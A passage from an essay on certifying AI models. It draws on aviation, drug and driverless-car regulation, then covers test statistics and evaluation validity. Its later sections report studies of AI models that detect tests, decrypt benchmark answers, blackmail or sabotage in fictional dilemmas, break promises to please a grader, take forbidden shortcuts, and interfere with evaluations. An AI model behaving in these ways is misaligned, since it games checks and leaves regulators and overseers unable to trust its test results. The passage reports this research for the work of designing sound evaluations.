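Surveillance then failed too. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and the FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors, and pilots must practise handling the fault in a simulator.

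An AI certificate can easily depend on a similar assumption. Suppose a hospital's AI system passes because a nurse checks every dose it recommends. The testers should then slip some wrong doses into a busy shift and count how many the nurses catch.

### How regulators test medicines

In 1937, the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Congress passed the 1938 drug law in response.

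A company now starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find a tolerable dose, and to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. The last trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* reports that the FDA has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials before approval. Each stage exposes more people, but only after a smaller group has come through the previous one. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell which headaches or heart attacks the drug caused, because some patients get them whatever they take.

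The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as treating one type of cancer in adults, and the company may not advertise it for anything else. Doctors may still prescribe it for other conditions. An operating domain for an AI model could work in much the same way, restricting the developer but not its customers. That would be tolerable for a writing assistant, but it would not stop somebody from using a model to help make a weapon.

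Thalidomide is probably the clearest case of an approval requirement preventing harm. Companies in dozens of countries sold it as a sedative, and it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete. Each time, the company had to resubmit it, and the agency's 60-day limit started again. If Kelsey had let the deadline pass, the drug could have gone on sale. It still reached some American patients through samples given to doctors, and *Certified Safe* cites an FDA count of 17 affected births.

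Waiting for approval has also kept useful drugs from patients. British doctors treated angina, a type of chest pain, with propranolol from the mid-1960s, but the FDA did not approve that use until 1973. The victims of such a delay are much harder to identify than the victims of thalidomide, so an agency gets less blame for them.

### What happened to 222 approved medicines

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, the FDA had acted on new safety problems with 32 percent of them, or about 71. The median follow-up was 11.7 years.

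Of the 123 actions, 61 were boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, and 59 were safety announcements, according to the medical reporter Janet Fricker. Companies withdrew only three of the medicines, or 1.4 percent, for safety reasons. In most of the other cases, the FDA had been right to let the drug on the market but wrong about some of its risks, and it corrected the instructions, so the one-in-three figure should not be read as a false-pass rate.

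The study also covers only approved drugs and has no comparison group, so it can't show how many dangerous drugs the FDA rejected, or how many their makers dropped because they expected a rejection. It counts only problems found by 2017.

The trials were too small and too short to catch everything. According to the medical magazine The Hospitalist, most trials behind an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000, the chance of even one case appearing among 1,000 people given the drug in a trial is only about 18 percent, and doctors might attribute a single case to chance. If a million people then take the drug, about 200 of them will have liver failure. The median time from approval to the first safety action was 4.2 years, so a six-month trial could hardly have revealed many of these problems.

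Downing and colleagues found that drugs had more safety problems later if the FDA approved them close to its review deadline or through its accelerated pathway, which allows approval on less complete evidence. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest, perhaps because they were the easy cases. The worry is hard cases decided close to a deadline, which an AI agency would also face if it had to rule on a new frontier model within a few weeks.

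A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69 percent) approved between 2011 and 2020 had a later safety action. That rate is higher than the earlier study's, but it includes every new entry in the label's ordinary list of warnings, which the earlier study left out. Only six of the 52 drugs got a boxed warning, and companies withdrew two for safety reasons.

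The FDA expects to learn more about a medicine after approving it. Of 110 medicines that it approved between 2009 and 2012, 97 came with at least one compulsory follow-up study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. When the FDA approves a drug, it is therefore partly deciding that the remaining questions can be answered while the drug is in use.

### Permits for driverless cars

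California requires a permit for each stage of a driverless car's development. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply to offer rides to the public. Under rules that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, the company must submit a safety case and, for ordinary cars, complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the department can now restrict where, how fast and in what weather a fleet drives. To charge passengers, a company needs separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The commission approved a Waymo filing in August 2026, more than six months after Waymo first submitted it.

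Meeting the mileage requirement proves very little about injury risk. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers in the areas it serves have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver has about an 83 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. Even a driver with five times that crash rate has a 39 percent chance. The test miles can reveal a car that keeps stopping in junctions, but most of the evidence about serious crashes has to come from the safety case. The DMV reviews the safety case and may consult outside experts, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley.

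According to a paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test self-driving cars with a driver, but only six have received permits to test without one. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its permits to test without a driver and to offer rides to the public after a crash in October 2023. Another vehicle had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her along the road, and the DMV accused the company of withholding part of the video.

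### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

Waymo chose the method, but it used crash reports that federal law requires, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to allow for the roughly one third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This adjustment favors Waymo, but it is too small to account for an 82 percent gap.

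An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reached the same general conclusion. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure varied a lot between cities, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate of these crashes was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

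Waymo still has too few miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over the distance Waymo has covered. The company accepts this limit and doesn't report deaths separately. It also pools results from many versions of its software, so a bad update could go unnoticed in the average for a while.

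### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city that had them.

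Waymo already knew about the problem. It had paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen drives into closed work zones. It resumed service later in the year, and the DMV concluded that the earlier fixes had not worked. Waymo says nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the episodes were largely isolated.

The ban and the crash record are compatible. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too little on freeways to make a comparison there. A car that drives into a closure adds to the crash count only if it hits something, so passing a metre from a road worker is not counted.

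Even a comparison that included freeways could miss the problem, because an average gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose one mile in 10,000 goes through a work zone, and Waymo's cars are 100 times as likely to injure somebody there as elsewhere. Their overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, still 82 percent below the human rate, but people who work in those zones would have good reason to object.

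The ban may lead to more injuries if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, because some people who would have taken a Waymo will drive themselves. Nobody has the freeway figures to settle this. The DMV's case for the ban is that the cars had a known fault, a repair had failed, and the cars might meet another closure any day. The DMV also kept the restriction narrow. Waymo still serves city streets, and on freeways it has gone back to the first stage, testing with a specialist behind the wheel. To resume freeway service, it must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

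An AI regulator could use the same kind of partial restriction. If a certified model turned out to give dangerous help when connected to laboratory equipment, the regulator could withdraw that use and leave the rest of the certificate in force. This works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because nobody can enforce the restriction on copies that people have downloaded.

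### Which of these advantages AI could have

All three schemes cover products with a fairly narrow use. Even driving, the most open-ended of the three, produced situations that neither Waymo nor the DMV had under control. Developers can build an AI product for one job, such as reading X-rays, and a regulator can certify it for that job. Narrowing a general-purpose assistant in this way would remove most of what customers pay for.

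Regulators of these products also know many of the causes of failure. Aircraft engineers can draw on a century of crashes. AI developers can list common failures, such as invented facts or obedience to instructions hidden in a web page, but they usually can't predict which requests will cause them. As Stanovsky and colleagues argue, there is no good theory of how these models behave, and regulation can't create one. Of everything that AI lacks, this understanding is probably the hardest to acquire.

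Counting harm should be easier, because a crash leaves damage and a car records its miles. But driverless-car companies had to report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteered its mileage. An AI law could avoid this gap by making developers report incidents along with how much people use each model and for what. Some harms would still go uncounted, because a person who loses money after bad advice may never connect the loss to the advice.

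Incident reporting is the easiest of these advantages to copy. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties, so the FAA hears about dangers that have not yet killed anybody. The DMV acted against Waymo before any of its cars had hit a worker. AI developers can see near misses in their own records, such as a filter cutting off an answer after the user has already received half of a dangerous procedure, and the law could require them to report these. Reports would have to come much faster than they do for drugs. If a safety problem took 4.2 years to come to light, the model would probably have left the market long before then.

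Near misses would matter more for AI than they have for older industries, which learned mostly from deaths. A poisonous medicine led to the 1938 drug law, and a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon led to the creation of the FAA, as Mark and Scher (2025) recall in *Governing AI R&D*. A regulator can also learn after the harm is done when chatbots give bad tax advice. For biological weapons, it would have to act when an AI produces a half-finished procedure for making one, because the first complete procedure could kill more people than all the plane crashes that led to safer flying.

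## Setting the number of tests and reading a clean pass

If one complete weapon-making procedure is too many, a certifier will want a test result with no failures. Suppose testers send a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. A model that fails on average once in 500 requests would have a 55 percent chance of doing the same, so the result rules out only models that fail much more often than that.

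### The rule of three

Call the chance that the model fails on a single request p. If the requests are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

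| Independent tests, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |

Bloomfield and Rushby give "no more than once in a million demands" as an example of how rare a failure should be in an assured system. At that rate, a popular chatbot could still fail 100 times a day.

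Testers can learn more from each test by concentrating on dangerous requests. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations asks for something dangerous, which is 10,000 of the 100 million conversations each day. If testers send 3,000 similar requests and see no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent, or ten harmful answers a day. Reaching the same bound with ordinary conversations would take 30 million tests, nearly all of them on harmless topics such as recipes and spreadsheets.

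The 95 percent means that a model with a failure rate of 1 percent would pass all 300 tests only about 5 percent of the time. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that this particular model's failure rate is below 1 percent, but that chance also depends on how likely the model was to be bad before anybody tested it.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good models. With 300 requests and a limit of 1 percent, a model whose true failure rate is 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of passing. More tests reduce these false fails without adding false passes. With 1,000 requests, the rule can allow four failures, and the same model passes 44 percent of the time. With 3,000 requests, it can allow 20 failures, and the model passes 92 percent of the time. Under any of these rules, a model right at the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The certifier has to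 choose the number of requests and allowed failures before testing starts, because testers who keep adding requests until the result looks good will pass more bad models than the formula predicts.

### Similar prompts count for less

The formula treats every request as a fresh draw, but testers often write one request and then reword it many times. Suppose a battery of 3,000 prompts consists of 100 groups, each with 30 versions of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others too. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if the versions behave independently and 1 if they always give the same result. With a correlation of 0.5, the battery is worth far fewer independent prompts than it contains:

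3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194

The bound therefore rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.5 percent. If the testers had written 1,000 different requests with three versions of each, their 3,000 prompts would count as 1,500, and the bound would be 0.2 percent.

Testers estimate the correlation by checking whether failures cluster, so they cannot estimate it from a clean run, which has no failures. They can instead take a figure from older models or from models with planted flaws. Without such a figure, the cautious choice is to count each group as one test, which gives a bound of 3 percent.

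Scoring mistakes also weaken the evidence from a clean run. If an AI judge misses three in ten harmful answers, 3,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as about 2,100 scored without mistakes.

### Trying again until the model passes

Suppose a bad model has a 10 percent chance of passing. If its developer may submit it five times, and the attempts are independent, it has a 41 percent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). This can happen even when the developer acts in good faith, changing the model a little after each failure and believing that the problem is fixed.

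A stricter test can compensate for the extra attempts. A model with a 1 percent failure rate has about a 5 percent chance of a clean run on 300 requests, and a 22 percent chance of at least one clean run in five attempts. Requiring about 460 clean requests instead of 300 lowers the five-attempt chance to about 5 percent. The extra requests add little work, but the certifier has to limit the number of attempts in advance and count every one. It also has to use new prompts each time, because a developer with a copy of the prompts could try fifty versions in private and submit one that it already knows will pass.

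Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that fixing one fault in a program can introduce another. Running the program for a long time without a failure caused by the change seems to be the only way to become confident in the repair. Clean results from before the repair therefore count for less, and a cautious certifier would restart the count of clean tests.

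### How many passing models are dangerous

Someone reading a certificate wants to know how likely a certified model is to be dangerous. That depends on the test and on how many dangerous models developers submit.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models and 5 percent of them are dangerous. The battery catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones. Of the 50 dangerous models, 40 fail and 10 pass. Of the 950 safe models, 95 fail and 855 pass. So about 1.2 percent of the passing models (10 of 865) are dangerous, and about 70 percent of the failing models (95 of 135) are safe.

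The same battery gives very different results when the share of dangerous models changes:

| Dangerous share of submitted models | Dangerous share of passing models | Safe share of failing models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.2 percent | 93 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.2 percent | 70 percent |
| 20 percent | 5.3 percent | 33 percent |
| 50 percent | 18 percent | 11 percent |

Nobody knows which row applies to frontier models, and the answer may change as models become more capable. A battery that produced trustworthy certificates in one year could produce much less trustworthy ones three years later, even if it still catches 80 percent of dangerous models.

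If most failing models are safe, developers will press for a second test. Suppose the 135 failing models take a second battery with the same error rates, and those that pass get a certificate. The number of safe models refused falls from 95 to about 10, but the number of dangerous models certified rises from 10 to 18. The second battery would have to be considerably better than the first to avoid this.

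Real schemes will handle far fewer models. With 20 submissions a year and the 5 percent figure, a regulator would wrongly refuse about two models a year and certify a dangerous one about every five years. Developers would complain about the refusals every year, while the regulator might have no evidence of a false pass for a long time. This could easily push officials to loosen the test.

### People who search for failures

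The rule of three, like any result from a random sample, does not cover an attacker who searches for failures. Suppose a strange phrase always gets past a model's refusals, but only one ordinary request in 10 million contains it. Testers who sample ordinary requests would need about 30 million of them for a 95 percent chance of finding the phrase. An attacker might find it in an afternoon by studying how the model reacts to similar phrases, and could then post it online.

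Attackers can also repeat a request. If a request has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer each time, an attacker who sends it 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Limits on repeated requests can therefore matter as much as the refusal rate.

A certifier can get a bound that applies to attackers by counting people instead of prompts. If 30 skilled testers each spend a week attacking the model and none succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10 percent on the share of similar people who would succeed in a week. If 1,000 such people tried, as many as 100 might succeed. The bound is weak for such an expensive test, and it applies only to people with the same skills, tools and time.

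### Where testing stops being practical

Safety engineers studied these limits long before language models existed. Test flights cannot confirm that an aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion target, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing flight software has the same limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the software may fail in only one ten-hour mission in a billion, testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years to see one failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate reliability at such levels.

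Finding and fixing faults one at a time doesn't get around this. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time after 40 failures and repairs was 22 times the average time the system could then run before failing. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early. The remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the system less. In one set of large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

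*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the rule of three to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Showing that the fleet's death rate is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than for human drivers.

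RAND also estimated that measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among engineers, objected that 100 cars is a tiny fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is right, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has more or less released its product. Waymo has now driven almost as far as RAND's first figure, but it did so while carrying the public, so a regulator could not have had that evidence before the first release.

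Language models are in one respect easier to test than cars, because testers can send a model thousands of requests at once. At one cent each, 3 million requests would cost $30,000. For a similar reason, Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for their extreme target.

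Checking the answers takes the most work. At ten minutes each, 3 million answers would keep about 250 experts busy for a year. An AI judge could read the answers first and flag those that seem harmful for experts to check. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, the experts would have about 3,000 answers to check, which would take 500 hours. They would not see the harmful answers the judge missed.

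Long tasks are even harder to test. An AI agent might work on a piece of software for eight hours before it does something dangerous. Running three million such tasks would take about 100 days with 10,000 copies of the agent working in parallel, and someone would still have to work out what each copy had done.

### Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards

Developers often put a separate filter behind the model, which might reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose 3,000 clean tests show that the model gives a harmful answer to at most one dangerous request in 1,000, and another 3,000 show that the filter misses at most one harmful answer in 1,000. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in a million, after 6,000 tests instead of 3 million.

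As with an aircraft's two pumps, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who work separately tend to get the same ones wrong. A request in a rare language or a home-made code might confuse both the model and its filter. In the worst case, the filter would miss all of the model's harmful answers, and the combined rate would be one in 1,000.

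If the model fails once in 1,000 requests, checking the filter on 3,000 of the model's actual wrong answers would take 3 million requests, which is the number the shortcut was meant to avoid.

### Forecasting failures that no test has found

Recent methods get more information out of each request. Suppose a model refuses a request 9,999 times out of 10,000. A single attempt will almost certainly record a refusal, just as it would for a request the model always refuses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimated each request's chance of success, then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous requests in a small test to a much larger number of requests.

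For example, if the worst request in 100 succeeds one time in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>) and the worst in 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>), the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then succeed about one time in 60, although no request in the original test had a success rate close to that.

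The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, and 34 percent were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a licensing decision, since the true value could be one in 100 when the forecast is one in 1,000. Such a forecast is still much better than a clean result from 900 requests, which gives no information about how bad the worst of 90,000 might be.

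Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce a specific dangerous sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. The researchers checked it only on deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect it to work at larger scales, but a popular model receives billions of requests a day, and nobody has checked a forecast of that size. Butler and Finelli warned about this kind of extrapolation. An experiment can show that a statistical model is accurate when failures are common enough to count, but that gives little reason to trust it when failures are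 too rare to count.

Another method estimates the rate of rare failures by making them more common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activity as it runs. They collect harmful answers from this version and correct for how much less likely the original model is to give them. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20 percent of the time, and those answers are on average 2,000 times less likely from the original. The original's rate is then about one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of about this size with 500 samples per request. The same number of samples from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95 percent of the time.

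The estimate can be too low if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does. It also covers only the request the testers chose, so they still have to choose the right requests. And the certifier needs access to the model's internals, which developers do not give to ordinary customers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem for testers who lack that access.

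### Using earlier evidence to run fewer tests

A certifier usually has some evidence about a model before testing it. It may have tested the developer's previous model, or it may know that the developer removed the most dangerous material from the training data. The simplest way to use such evidence is to count it as a number of clean tests. Suppose the limit is 0.1 percent, so a pass takes 3,000 clean requests, and the previous model passed 20,000. If the certifier decides that each old result should count as a tenth of a new one, the old results count as 2,000 and the new model needs 1,000 more.

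The choice of a tenth assumes that the two models are alike in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and none exists for language models either. A developer's good record also helps less than one might expect. If all ten of a developer's earlier models turned out to be safe and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance, or about 92 percent, that the next one is safe.

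Earlier evidence also matters more when the possible fault is rare. Suppose a certifier is 90 percent sure that a new model has no serious fault. If the possible fault would show up in 1 percent of requests, 300 clean tests reduce the remaining doubt from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. If it would show up in one request in 10,000, the same tests reduce the doubt only to 9.7 percent, and almost all the confidence comes from what the certifier believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion for ordinary software. An engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million only if they more or less believed that before the test.

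Somebody therefore has to judge how good the earlier evidence is. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that expert judgement will always play some part in such claims, because much of the uncertainty comes from what people do not know. A certifier can make its experts write down their figure for the credit before they see the new results, so that a developer cannot talk them into a higher one. The certificate should then list the 1,000 new tests separately from the credit for 2,000 old ones, so that a reader who distrusts the credit can work out that the new tests alone support a bound of only 0.3 percent.

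## Running the battery so that scores reflect behaviour in use

A bound on a model's failure rate is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it will with customers. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for about seven years. The laboratories measured the cars' exhaust accurately, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed

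A manufacturer needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car model, and the agency publishes the test. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds for about 11 miles. The wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves, which almost never happens on a road.

Volkswagen wrote software to recognise when a car was being tested for emissions. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's violation notice, which lists the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure among the software's inputs. If these inputs matched the test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In all normal driving it made them less effective, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), of the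 Congressional Research Service, put the number of cars affected in the United States at nearly half a million.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, discovered the problem by paying engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, although both had met it on rollers in California's own laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit, which suggested that neither the equipment nor the roads caused the Volkswagens' high readings.

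The engineers published their road-test results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled the cars for a software update. California tested them again and found little improvement. Volkswagen confessed only after regulators made it clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The confession came in September 2015, 16 months after the study.

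An AI model can also learn during training to behave differently in tests, without anybody intending it. Outsiders would find this harder to catch than they would with a car, because anybody can rent a car and drive it on a public road, but the records of what people ask a chatbot and what it answers are usually private.

### Testers who stop too early

Even if a model hides nothing, testers can miss what it can do. In July 2025, the AI company xAI reported that its model Grok 4 answered about 25 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. With tools such as web search, its score rose to about 39 percent, and a version that ran several copies of the model together reached 44 percent. Under a regulatory ceiling of 40 percent, the first two versions would have passed and the third would have failed.

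Testers can't correct for the effect of a scaffold (the software and instructions around a model) by adding a fixed number of points. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same scaffold raised one model to the top score on one measure and left another unchanged. Prompts don't transfer reliably between models either. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell tests from real conversations. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another.

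Sometimes testers measure a different model from the one they intended to test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 handed over to the older Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in the firm's index. That is acceptable if the certificate covers the service that customers use, but if it covers the underlying model, those tasks tested the wrong one.

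The usual sign of weak elicitation is a score that is still rising when the testers run out of time. If they get dangerous help on 10 percent of tasks after 50 hours and 20 percent after 100, they have no reason to think the score has levelled off. Stopping would be easier to defend if the score had risen only from 20 to 21 percent in the second 50 hours. A certifier should therefore ask for results at several levels of effort.

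It can also check the testers by giving them a model with a planted flaw, such as a known skill that the model hides unless the user types a password. All this takes expert time, and the strongest methods involve training the model further.

### Questions that leak

Public test questions and their answers tend to end up in training data. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers get onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites. A model that can search the web may also come across the answers during the test. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

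The effect of leaked test questions depends on the kind of test. If a regulator limits what a model can do, leaked answers make the model look more capable and may cause a false fail. If the regulator counts harmful answers, a developer can train the model to refuse the leaked questions, which may cause a false pass. Testers can check for either effect by comparing results on the old questions with results on new ones of the same difficulty. A model that refuses 99 percent of the old questions and 90 percent of the new ones was probably trained on the old ones.

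If an expert needs three hours to write and check each new question, a set of 500 takes 1,500 hours, most of a year's work for one person. When testers send the questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can record them. Unless a contract prevents this or the testers run the model on their own machines, each secret set is safe to use only once per developer.

### Training to the test

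A developer can also train on cases that merely resemble the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of them.

The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but the rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15 percent. When the example responses also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent. However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

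A much smaller set of conversations, in which a human faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, produced the same improvement on the test. The model trained on these conversations also did better in the separate audit. A certifier that saw only the test scores could not have told the two models apart.

A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the same problem. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

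Models can also learn to produce whatever their grader favours. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

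A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. These models never went on sale, and safety training might have changed the result. But the experiment shows that a model's apparent honesty can depend heavily on what it has learned the grader rewards. A certification test is also a grader, so a model of this kind may pass any test if it can infer what that test rewards.

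Training towards a test isn't always harmful. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after several incidents, then built tests from the failures. As the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. Because the tests came from real work, a better score was more likely to carry over to use. A regulator can allow such training but should keep a separate set of tests that the developer never sees, and require the developer to disclose any training on similar cases.

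Some models break the rules of the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute gave five models cybersecurity tasks, and that each took forbidden shortcuts in 8 to 14 percent of runs. In July 2026, AI agents interfered with an evaluation they were taking. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low, and cites recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Testers need to read what a model did as well as its final score, because a forbidden shortcut can make the model look more skilled than it is and is also direct evidence of how it behaves.

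### Models that recognise a test

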